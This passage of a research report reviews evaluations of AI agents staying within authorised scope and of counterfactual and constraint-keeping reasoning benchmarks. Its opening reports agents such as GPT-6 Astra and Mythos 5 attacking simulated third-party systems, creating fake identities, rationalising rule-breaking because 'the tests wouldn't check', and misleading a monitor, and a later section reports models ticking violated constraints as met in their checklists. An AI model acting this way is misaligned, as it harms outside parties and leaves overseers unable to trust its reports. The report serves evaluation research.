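Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card (the safety document released with the model) describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks against open-source maintainers and created fake identities. A simulation can reasonably test whether an agent stays within its scope, but it can't establish that the attack would work on a real system.

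Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that when the task stated the scope explicitly, Astra still left it in a minority of cases. Those cases are the most informative because the agent can't have been relying on a gap in the instructions. But we can't tell from a violation rate whether Astra overlooked the rule or noticed it and carried on, which is why the replays of the Claude incidents are so useful.

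OpenAI ranks the two models in the opposite order, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. These results needn't conflict with AISI's finding, which is about supply-chain attacks in particular, while OpenAI's figures are for going beyond the authorised target. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Neither ranking reliably predicts what the models would do under different instructions.

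Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the results hard to interpret, since a correct inference about a badly disguised test is less worrying than an excuse. But a scope that forbids certain targets also applies in a simulation, so guessing correctly that the environment is fake doesn't give the model permission to attack them. In the July incidents, some agents made the same guess and were wrong, which shows the danger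 of treating it as permission.

Agents can also interpret a rule conveniently so that they technically comply with it. In one of Anthropic's stress tests, a model argued that publishing a package to a software registry didn't count as attacking the registry. Training provides clearer examples of knowing violation. For most recent Claude models, an automated classifier flagged between 2 and 3% of training episodes as cases in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The most common argument in the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, at 42%, was that the tests wouldn't check. These violations were mild, and the counts depend on another model's judgement, but a model that reasons this way has clearly noticed the rule.

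Models sometimes follow explicit restrictions. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of a July incident in which OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had a task with no honest solution and instructions that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. None of the production Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, or scoring well by illegitimate means, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs.

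Replays of the Mythos 5 incident provide the most direct test of whether an agent can recognise a rule and still fail to follow it. Anthropic inserted a message near the points where the model had taken harmful actions, stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped 90% of the time, so it could evidently understand and apply the rule. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity came after the message, and 40% of the time when three turns did, although it could still read the message. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model lost track of the rule or gave it less weight than finishing the task. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

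## Can a model hold on to premises that contradict what it knows?

Claude Mythos 5 should have given up the premise that it had no internet access, because the evidence suggested that it did. In an invented scenario, however, a model usually has to keep the premises even when they contradict what it knows. If radio waves can pass through steel under the rules of a game, the player and anyone checking the player's plans have to accept this, regardless of what they know about physics.

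A language model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training, as distinct from what it reads in the prompt. A *counterfactual premise* is false in the actual world, so it usually contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

### Overriding one fact and keeping the rest

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To reach the expected answer, Italy, a model has to override what it learned about Paris being in France but still recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It answers "France" if it skips the override, and it can't connect the tower with Italy if it sets aside everything it learned about Paris.

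The question leaves open which facts stay the same. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for a French world's fair, so one could argue that an Italian Paris would never have had it. The expected answer depends on changing as little else as possible, much like Lewis's Analysis 1 for fiction.

The main experiment used cause and effect instead of geography. Yamin and colleagues gave models a premise of the form "assume that A causes B", then asked a yes-or-no question about causes, so guessing would score 50%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), which reasons at length before it answers. They also *fine-tuned* (further trained) a copy of GPT-4o on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations.

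| How the premise relates to what the model learned | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly higher after fine-tuning |
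| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High for all; nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, their answers switched between the premise and the learned fact. Yamin and colleagues report this failure for the models as a group and do not mention GPT-5 as an exception.

But the near-chance score probably overstates the problem. If rain makes deserts expand, cacti have more land to grow on, but heavy rain still rots their roots, since the premise doesn't change that. A model that answers "no" to the cactus question may have accepted the premise and relied on a different background fact from the one the question writer had in mind. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what else the premise changes.

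Yamin and colleagues also suspected that companies' efforts to make their models factually accurate make them less likely to accept false premises. To remove that influence, they trained small models from scratch on a network of invented facts, until the models could combine two facts they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned these models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. In some, the premise changed the first fact in the chain (if Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?). In others, it changed the second, as in the Eiffel Tower question. In the rest, it was irrelevant (if New York were in Canada, where would the Eiffel Tower be?).

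The small models quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise named. This gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, because "Italy" already appears in it, but it would also give "Canada" if an irrelevant premise mentioned Canada. Their accuracy on irrelevant premises never became good, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples were of that kind. Fine-tuning did bring them to 100% on a control task, in which they wrote out the intermediate steps of ordinary factual questions. The trouble was therefore specific to counterfactual premises, not a general result of further training.

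Mixing counterfactual questions into the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest group, and did so sooner when a special marker identified the counterfactual questions. So a model can learn both operations, at least in a tiny world of two-step chains. But Yamin and colleagues warn that such training can harm factual recall.

### When a word does the work of a premise

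The shortcut of repeating "Italy" resembles what Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) had found two years earlier in much weaker models. *Counterfactual reasoning* tested five language models on sentences about hypothetical situations. The models consistently let the scenario override real-world knowledge, but for most of them the effect came largely from simple word cues.

A model can complete "If penguins lived in the desert, they would walk on ..." with "sand" just because "sand" often appears near "desert" in ordinary writing, without using the word "if" or working out anything about desert penguins. When Li and colleagues reduced the help from both word cues and world knowledge, only GPT-3 remained sensitive to the finer meaning of counterfactual sentences (for example, that "if the door had been locked" implies it wasn't), and word associations still influenced its answers.

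They also found that models overrode world knowledge more reliably where that knowledge was stronger. This seems to count against the idea Yamin and colleagues favour, that a firmly learned fact is harder to set aside. But one experiment had models complete sentences and the other had them judge causal claims, so comparing the two can't settle the matter. A test of whether a model has accepted a premise should still include questions whose correct answer doesn't appear in the prompt and isn't closely associated with it.

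### Separating logic from belief

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All pigs are birds, and all birds can fly, so all pigs can fly" is valid. People tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accept invalid ones with believable conclusions, which psychologists call belief bias.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a set of 1,800 problems called CounterLogic to measure this bias in models. They made true statements ("all cats are felines") and false ones ("some cats are not felines") from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and used them to write 200 problems in each of nine standard forms of argument. Half of the arguments are valid, and within each form half of the problems agree with known facts and half conflict with them.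 A model that judged only the logic would do equally well whether or not a problem agreed with the facts.

GPT-4o rewrote the problems in everyday language so that models couldn't just recognise a textbook formula. In one problem, if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. The problem adds that some aircraft are not planes, and the question is whether any cars aren't vehicles. There must be some, because otherwise all aircraft would be planes, but a small reasoning model answered "no". When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", the same model correctly answered "yes", presumably because some vehicles aren't cars in reality.

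Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets, and told the models to ignore whether the premises were true. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it didn't, a drop of 14 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), reported a larger drop of 27 points, from 96% to 69%.

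The difference seems to come from which datasets were averaged. In the later paper, the 11 models average about 96% and 68% on a dataset of syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). These figures nearly match the earlier headline result, so the 27-point drop probably came from syllogisms alone.

The drop varies so much between datasets that the 14-point average is a poor guide to the drop on any one of them. The figures below, in percentage points, come from the later paper's scores on valid arguments. The last two columns cover that paper's two *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

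| Dataset | Average drop, 11 models | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterLogic | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Syllogisms | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| FOLIO (deductions from short narratives) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| LogicBench (mixed logic problems) | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts (altered passages) | 4 | 4 | −14 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 13 | 18 | 23 |

CounterLogic, the dataset designed to isolate the effect, shows an average drop of only 4 points, but the drop varies widely between forms of argument. It was small for "if p then q; p; therefore q" and about 32 points for "p or q; not p; therefore q". The researchers link the larger drops to negation. Lengthening the chain of reasoning made little difference.

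Only CounterLogic and the syllogisms came with labels for whether each conclusion was true. For the other datasets, the researchers asked the models themselves, and in KNOT this produced about 15 cases that conflicted with known facts for every one that agreed. The bottom four rows are therefore less trustworthy, especially the −14, which comes from few cases and varied a lot between runs.

In the same paper, the researchers tested a simple remedy called "Flag & Reason". They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually true, then asked in a second message whether it followed from the premises. This halved the average drop to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. The earlier version of the paper, which called the method "Self-Segregate", reported a fall from 27 points to 11 and a gain of 7.5 points in accuracy. GPT-4o benefited most, with its accuracy on syllogisms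 rising from 87% to nearly 100%.

Putting both questions in one message gave no benefit. Joishy and colleagues think that answering the factual question separately helps the model distinguish between what it knows and what follows from the premises. The method can also overcorrect. On LogicBench, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions from 58% to 88%, but lowered its accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions from 63% to 43%. The model had apparently gone from favouring known facts to being biased against them. Someone using this method to check proposals should therefore also try it on a few that work in both the real world and the scenario.

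### Searching through the consequences

A model that accepts a premise still has to work out what follows from it. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests this step by itself. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions use nonsense names, so models have no relevant facts to fall back on. In a simplified example, Kelp causes Ziklo and Ziklo causes Blaf, and the model has to decide whether Blaf would occur without Kelp. The real questions involve five to nine events.

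Most of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, did little better than guessing when they answered directly. GPT-4o scored 52.8%. CausalCoT, a step-by-step method from earlier research, raised its score to 75.8%, and the paper's own method, CoIn, raised it to 89.4%.

CoIn has the model treat the question as a search in five phases:

1. *Extraction:* list the causal links and the known facts.
2. *Abduction:* infer which background conditions must hold, given what actually happened.
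3. *Intervention:* replace the rule for the changed event with the value that the question imposes, here "Kelp does not occur".
4. *Forward inference:* find an event whose causes are all known, work out whether it occurs, and repeat until the answer is reached. If an event can't yet be decided, try another.
5. *Back-tracking:* recalculate every event from its rule and compare the result with the earlier one. A mismatch means that an earlier step may need to change.

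CoIn includes explicit steps for the two operations that the Eiffel Tower question requires, since its third phase is the override and its second preserves everything else. It also needs a model that can follow the procedure. It raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 51.6% to 89.8% but did not help the older GPT-3 models.

Chen and colleagues call the final phase "validation", but in this report's terms it is a consistency check, since the model compares its conclusions with its own list of rules. If the model wrote down a link incorrectly in the first phase, the recalculation would confirm the mistake. This matters more with counterfactual premises than with nonsense names, because a model could write down the familiar fact instead of the premise.

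A smaller test does include such conflicts. It uses questions from CLadder, an older dataset in which some causal stories contradict common sense. CoIn scored 79%, against about 65% for CausalCoT and 64% for direct answers, and did about as well on those stories as on the rest. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two Gemini 1.5 models.

### Has the drop shrunk?

Reasoning models probably can when the arguments are short and formal. On the two datasets with proper labels, the two reasoning models in *Flying Pigs* lost at most 4 points when the conclusion was false, while GPT-4o lost 21 points on the syllogisms. But asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is not enough. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote apparently logical reasoning that ended in the believable answer, even though the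 prompt told them to ignore plausibility. The experiment limited each response to 512 tokens (word fragments), far fewer than reasoning models typically use, so it doesn't contradict the reasoning models' better results in *Flying Pigs*.

Researchers still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026. That year's SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, included a task with 960 syllogisms that balance validity against believability. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, the organisers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how far believability affected its answers, so a system kept its full score only if there was no effect.

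Open-ended scenarios are harder, and closer to what people ask of a model when they want inventive solutions. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Because these questions have no single correct answer, the researchers scored whether each causal step had support in the response, and whether the response as a whole respected the premise and covered the important mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

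Among responses that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 30.3%, and the other four models in 35% to 39%. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common for every model, at 49% for GPT-5.5 and up to 70% for the others. So when the best model gave a weak answer, it more often failed to work out the consequences of the premise than to hold on to the premise itself.

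These percentages exclude the stronger responses, where drift is presumably rarer. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, scored the responses. Its scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.83, against 0.94 between humans), but using a judge from the same family as the winning model is not ideal. The study also has no matching questions with true premises, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the premises being false.

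*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses matched questions, though its invented content is unfamiliar rather than contrary to fact. It replaces the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones, while keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning each question requires. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for a small model on questions that needed neither arithmetic nor reasoning about dates.

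When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real passage. Most of their errors came from reasoning less well about unfamiliar content. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the drop in accuracy on counterfactual problems. Joishy and colleagues tested this by replacing the categories in syllogisms with meaningless strings such as "nsjf". Accuracy was lower than with believable content but higher than with content that contradicted known facts, so familiar facts help a model when they agree with the logic and interfere when they don't.

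None of the 2026 studies repeats CounterLogic or Yamin and colleagues' causal questions on newer models. The improvement on syllogisms is well supported, but there is no comparable before-and-after measurement for long, open-ended scenarios.

### Why a checker that slips back errs in both directions

A version of the keypad game could have radio waves that pass through steel but not wood. The player has a remote control that opens the lock if its signal reaches the other side. The scenario allows a proposal to send the signal through the steel door but rules out a proposal to send it through the wooden panel beside the door.

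In the real world, steel blocks radio waves and wood lets them through. A checker that reverts to ordinary physics therefore rejects the steel door, which would work, and approves the wooden panel, which can't. The checker has dropped the counterfactual premise from P and put the ordinary fact back into B, so it rejects any proposal that needs the premise and accepts any that needs the ordinary fact.

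A checker that ignores an unusual premise about radio can still correctly judge proposals that don't involve radio. If eight out of ten proposals don't, it can score 80% while misjudging both of the proposals that the premise was invented to test.

The drops in the CounterLogic table cover only valid arguments, where the mistake is to reject a conclusion that follows. Joishy and colleagues also measured how much more often models answered "yes" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones, whatever the correct answer was. The difference was large and positive across the datasets. *Abstract Activation Spaces* also describes models that justified believable conclusions that didn't follow, and models that rejected unbelievable conclusions that did.

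Making the checker stricter would not fix this. A stricter checker would be even less likely to approve the steel door, and it would probably still approve the wooden panel, which agrees with everything it learned about radio.

When the same model proposes solutions and checks them, wrongful approvals are probably a greater danger than wrongful rejections. A model that has reverted to ordinary physics will tend to suggest the wooden panel and then approve it for the same reason. It may never suggest the steel door, so nobody would see it wrongly reject that option.

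A checker can also apply the premise too widely, as the small models did when they answered every question with the place named in the premise. It might conclude that radio waves pass through brick as well, or that the steel door no longer stops people. Testing for both problems takes at least three proposals: one that depends on the premise, one that depends on the ordinary fact, and one that the premise doesn't affect.

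## Do inventive proposals keep to the constraints that were stated?

Most scenarios have ordinary constraints, such as a budget, a short list of tools or a pair of wet socks. Unlike radio waves that pass through steel, these don't contradict anything a model has learned. But a constraint is often meant to rule out the first idea that comes to mind, so the model has to look for an unusual solution while still keeping to the constraint.

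### Everyday problems with awkward tools

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) was an early test, with 1,683 everyday problems. GPT-4 drafted each problem in three rounds. It began with a simple task, then gave an object a property that ruled out an earlier solution, and finally added objects that probably serve no purpose. In one problem, someone building a snowman has lost their gloves. They have thick wool socks, but the socks are damp and would make their hands colder. An answer that uses the socks as mittens ignores that constraint.

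Human checkers judged 1,306 of the problems solvable and 377 unsolvable with the tools provided. About 82% of the solvable problems required using an object in a way its makers never intended. The added details made the problems harder. On 200 problems that the researchers followed through all three rounds, the share of GPT-4's answers that were infeasible rose from 24% to 32% and then to 36%.

The researchers also compared seven models with 252 people from the UK on 323 of the problems, and had other people judge the answers. A randomly chosen human answer was correct 65% of the time. GPT-4 scored 62%, Claude 2 scored 53%, and the other five models scored between 35% and 42%.

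GPT-4's small deficit came from the unsolvable problems. It found a workable solution to 60% of all the problems, against 55% for people. But it recognised a problem as unsolvable and correctly explained why in only 2% of all cases, against 10% for people. If the sample contained the same proportion of unsolvable problems as the full set, GPT-4 did this for about one in ten of them, and people for a little under half. Any solution proposed for an unsolvable problem must break a constraint or miss the goal.

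Tian and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 200 infeasible GPT-4 answers into five main kinds, which are different types of failure under the notation given at the start of the report.

| Mistake | Share of errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in a way that doesn't work | 42.4% | Conflicts with background facts (B) |
| Taking steps that are unnecessary or don't reach the goal | 17.7% | Mostly not sufficient for the goal |
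| Using a tool that isn't available | 16.9% | Contradicts a premise (P) |
| Misjudging space, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case | 10.8% | Conflicts with background facts (B) |
| Ignoring a constraint on a tool or situation | 9.5% | Contradicts a premise (P) |

About a quarter of GPT-4's errors contradicted something in the description, and about half contradicted ordinary physical facts that the description didn't mention. A checker that compared the answers only with the stated constraints would have missed most of the errors.

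One problem in the instructions for the human judges shows how these failures can combine. A desk stands against a wall, and on it are a candle, a paper box without a top, some thumbtacks and some matches. The solver has to fix the candle to the wall so that no wax drips onto the desk. In one bad answer supplied by the researchers, the solver tacks the candle directly to the wall and lays the box on its side on the desk below. The first step conflicts with B, because thumbtacks won't easily hold a candle. The second breaks the stated constraint about the wax, because a box on its side can't catch the drips. In a good answer, the solver tacks the box to the wall and stands the candle in it.

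A proposal can come close to breaking a constraint and still satisfy it. In another problem, a hotel guest wants to reheat a pizza with an iron, an electric kettle, foil and a few other items, and the iron must not directly touch the pizza. GPT-4 proposed wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. A human participant wrapped it in foil and ironed it. Both answers satisfy the constraint, which rules out only direct contact. The researchers considered the human answer more efficient, though a cautious checker might well have rejected it.

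### What better prompts changed

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the errors on another 180 solvable problems. With *iterative step-wise reflection*, the model writes an answer, checks whether each step is physically feasible, and revises the answer, repeating the check until it finds nothing to change. With *divergent-convergent thinking*, the model lists what each object could be used for and discards the useless objects before writing a solution.

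Reflection cut GPT-4's infeasible answers by 9.7 percentage points, while divergent-convergent thinking cut them by 4.3. Divergent-convergent thinking raised the share of efficient solutions by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for reflection. Reflection didn't help Claude 2 or Llama 2. Llama 2 labeled its first answer mistaken every time, so the label didn't show whether the answer was right. Divergent-convergent thinking helped all three models, perhaps because it doesn't require a model to identify its own mistakes.

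*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with smaller effects. It used 100 MacGyver problems and GPT-4.1-mini, a newer OpenAI model. One prompt only asked for a solution. The other told the model to list the tools, break them into parts, work out the parts' physical properties and possible uses, justify each step, and then check the constraints. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The longer procedure raised feasibility from 3.44 to 3.52 and tool use from 4.22 to 4.31, but lowered creativity. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports a version of this experiment with a picture added to each problem, and there the longer procedure improved correctness only marginally.

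Qian and colleagues then tested ten models on 14,000 new tasks. The models could often pick a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part of it and the property that made it useful. Performance soon stopped improving with model size, and the GPT-5 family was worse at discovering unusual tools than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model that is weaker at logical reasoning. The researchers built the tasks by working backwards from an intended solution, so the scoring may reject a different idea that would also work. Even so, a key can pry open a box only if its tip is rigid, so a model that picks the key without considering the tip is right only by luck.

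None of these studies repeats the 2023 comparison with human judges on newer models, so we can't say how far the rate of infeasible answers has fallen since GPT-4, which gave them for 37.5% of the solvable problems. The later results suggest that telling a model to check the constraints doesn't help much by itself.

### Contradictions that build up in a story

A MacGyver problem states its constraints in one paragraph. In a story, every event adds a new one, because later events have to fit it. *Finding Flawed Fictions*, the source of the earlier definition of a continuity error, also describes a way to plant such errors in existing short stories:

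1. A model divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists facts that the first act establishes and keeps the moderately important ones.
3. It rewrites the whole story with one of those facts reversed.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model discards versions in which the changed lines don't seem to cause a contradiction, and at least three people check each of the rest.

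In an edited story, a woodcutter who is blind in the first act might read a letter in the third. People accepted about 70% of the edited stories. The final test had 207 edited stories and 207 untouched originals, so guessing would score 50%.

Undergraduate English majors classified 76% of a sample correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them, OpenAI's o1 scored about 70%, GPT-4o scored 64%, and several other models did little better than guessing. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best score was 61%. Longer reasoning generally didn't help; for example, o1 scored 71% at low reasoning effort and 69% at high.

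People's mistakes were mostly overlooked details, whereas the models often reported contradictions that weren't there. They treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, lost track of who was still alive, or flagged magic in a fairy tale. The last is a mistake about B, since talking animals are part of the background that readers bring to the genre.

The researchers then looked for errors in stories that models had written. They asked several models to summarise fairy tales and to retell others in a modern setting. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect errors, with a second pass to verify what it found.

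| Text | Share flagged in the human originals | Share flagged in the model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31% | 45% for the best model |
| Modern retellings | 14% | 27% for the best model, 53% for the worst |

In one tale, a dragon sleeps for a year, is woken by his brothers and then chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon in its summary is still asleep when he chases the prince. The retellings might keep an event unchanged even though it no longer fits the background. For example, a horse might speak to its owner in a modern city without surprising anyone.

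The detector is too unreliable for these percentages to be taken at face value. The originals in the second row are the same 207 untouched stories used in the detection test. The detector flagged 14% of them and had an overall accuracy of 74%, so it must have caught only about 62% of the planted errors. If it missed as many in the retellings, the worst model's true rate would be far above 53%. But a detector that misreads fairy-tale magic may raise more false alarms when the magic happens in a modern city. The summaries are even harder to interpret, because the originals were probably longer and the detector does worse on long stories. The models also date from early 2025 or before. It seems safe to conclude that these models introduced contradictions even when they had a consistent original to work from.

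### Refining a plan over six turns

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested what happens to the constraints when a user keeps asking for improvements to a research plan, as people usually do when brainstorming. A broken constraint is harder to notice in a research plan than a fault in code, because faulty code will usually fail a test, while a plan that has gone over budget looks as finished as any other.

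Kruthof wrote 38 briefs in 24 fields. Each has five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and a few forbidden moves. Seven models worked on every brief under four conditions, which gave 2,116 usable runs. In the first condition, the model wrote one proposal. In the second, the conversation lasted six turns, and the user mostly said "Continue." In the third, the user asked for something more novel, then a clearer mechanism, an extra component, a tighter causal argument, and finally the finished proposal. The fourth condition added two pauses for the model to review the brief. Throughout, the model had instructions to refuse any refinement that would violate a hard constraint and to say so.

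Another model scored each final proposal from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and 2 means it clearly violates one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the average fell from 3.77 for single proposals to 3.45 under pressure. GPT-5.4 gave lower scores, but the drop was almost the same, from 3.24 to 2.90.

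After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model to restate the constraints, without letting the answer affect the conversation. The models restated them almost perfectly. Kruthof therefore reports a "knows-but-violates" rate, the share of runs under pressure in which the model could restate the constraints but its final proposal scored below 4.

| Model | Rate with Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
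|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The name "knows but violates" overstates what this measure counts. With Opus as the judge, 91% of the runs it counted had only stretched a constraint. A proposal that goes right up to a constraint may be perfectly acceptable, as the foil-wrapped pizza shows. The brief also remained in the conversation, so the model could copy it instead of having to remember it.

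The rates also depend heavily on whether the judge assesses the constraints one by one or gives an overall score, and the two methods give results that can't both be right. When Opus assessed the constraints one by one, it marked an average of 7.6% of them as stretched or violated in Flash-Lite's runs under pressure. No brief has more than eight hard constraints, so any run with a failure must have failed at least 12.5% of them. At most 61% of Flash-Lite's runs can therefore have contained a failure, but the overall score put the figure at 76%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives at most 50%, while the overall score gives 75%.

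The human ratings are easier to interpret. Volunteers, including Kruthof, labelled every constraint in 109 of the runs as satisfied, stretched or violated. They found a violation in 2 of 26 single proposals (8%), 3 of 14 neutral conversations (21%) and 15 of 41 conversations under pressure (37%). The samples are small and the raters varied a great deal in strictness, but the difference between single proposals and conversations under pressure is large. Of the items rated by both people and the constraint-by-constraint judge, people flagged more than twice as many as the judge did.

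Part of that gap may come from the checklist each model put at the end of its proposal to show that it had met every constraint. Kruthof removed the checklist before people read the proposals, but the judge saw it. If it influenced the judge, this would be a milder version of the false acceptance in the Mythos 5 incident, where the agent's written reasoning misled the monitor.

### Restating a constraint while breaking it

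Kruthof prints one failure in full. The question in the brief is whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the size of measles outbreaks, and one constraint excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. In its first answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum at 1,000. The error stayed in the plan through all six turns, and the final checklist reads "No counties with < 1000 residents: Yes". Yet when asked to restate the constraints after the fifth turn, the model correctly gave 10,000.

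The proposal satisfies the rule in the checklist, but that rule was copied incorrectly from the brief. The recalculation at the end of CoIn has the same weakness. The model's restatements weren't entirely consistent either, as it gave the minimum as 1,000 after the second and fourth turns.

This case is a poor example of drift, though, because the mistake was there before the user applied any pressure and simply remained in the later turns. The case also suggests that the judge, Opus, was lenient. Opus gave the proposal a 3, the score for a stretched constraint, although the plan would admit a county of 5,000 people that the brief plainly excludes.

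The models' final checklists generally didn't help identify violations either. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which five of the models had stretched or violated a constraint. The checklist included that constraint in 229 cases, and the model marked it as met in 223 of them and as broken in none. The models didn't mark any of the 4,052 satisfied constraints as broken either. A model openly proposed changing a constraint only twice, although its instructions had told it to object.

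The two pauses to review the brief did not fix the problem, which suggests that forgetting was not the only cause. The rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as Claude's judge. It barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93% to 92%) or Flash-Lite (76% to 72%), and stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, four of the models received feedback from a monitor after each turn on which constraints they were breaking. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, by 26 points.

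An example in *Drift No More?* (2025) looks more hopeful. Over four turns, a user gave stylistic instructions that conflicted with the original constraints. GPT-4.1 kept to the constraints throughout. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns, then complied on the fourth, when it received a reminder. But a model can fix an overlong answer by shortening it, whereas a research plan that exceeds its budget may need a new design. The timing of the reminder may also matter, since it came immediately before the answer, while Kruthof's last review came two turns before the final proposal. Mythos 5 was also much more likely to follow a reminder about its scope when it had just read it.

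Under pressure, the five models failed to satisfy resource limits in 26% of checks, but prohibitions in only 4%. The first figure is rough because the benchmark had only seven resource limits. The difference makes sense, however, because each new component of a study costs money, and most additions have nothing to do with what the brief prohibits.

### Does novelty come at the expense of the constraints?

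Flash-Lite got much worse after the second turn of Kruthof's conversations, which asks for something more novel. The share of its proposals that fell short of full adherence rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, but only to 87% by the fifth. The request for novelty alone doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-5.4 received the same request and never exceeded 21%. When Kruthof asked for more rigour instead, the rates were still 50% for Flash-Lite, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for GPT-5.4, although many of those runs failed to complete. Under pressure, all seven models made their plans more complicated. This extra complexity explains the broken constraints at least as well as novelty does, and Kruthof didn't measure how novel the proposals were.

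In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the novelty of answers from small open models whose training data they could search. They defined originality as the share of short word sequences in an answer that don't occur in the model's training data. GPT-4o rated quality, which for MacGyver problems meant using the tools validly and solving the problem. The table gives both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with originality measured on six-word sequences.

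| Source of the MacGyver answers | Quality | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct (further trained to follow instructions) | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, asked to be novel | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, denial prompting | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Reference solutions | 0.91 | 0.80 |

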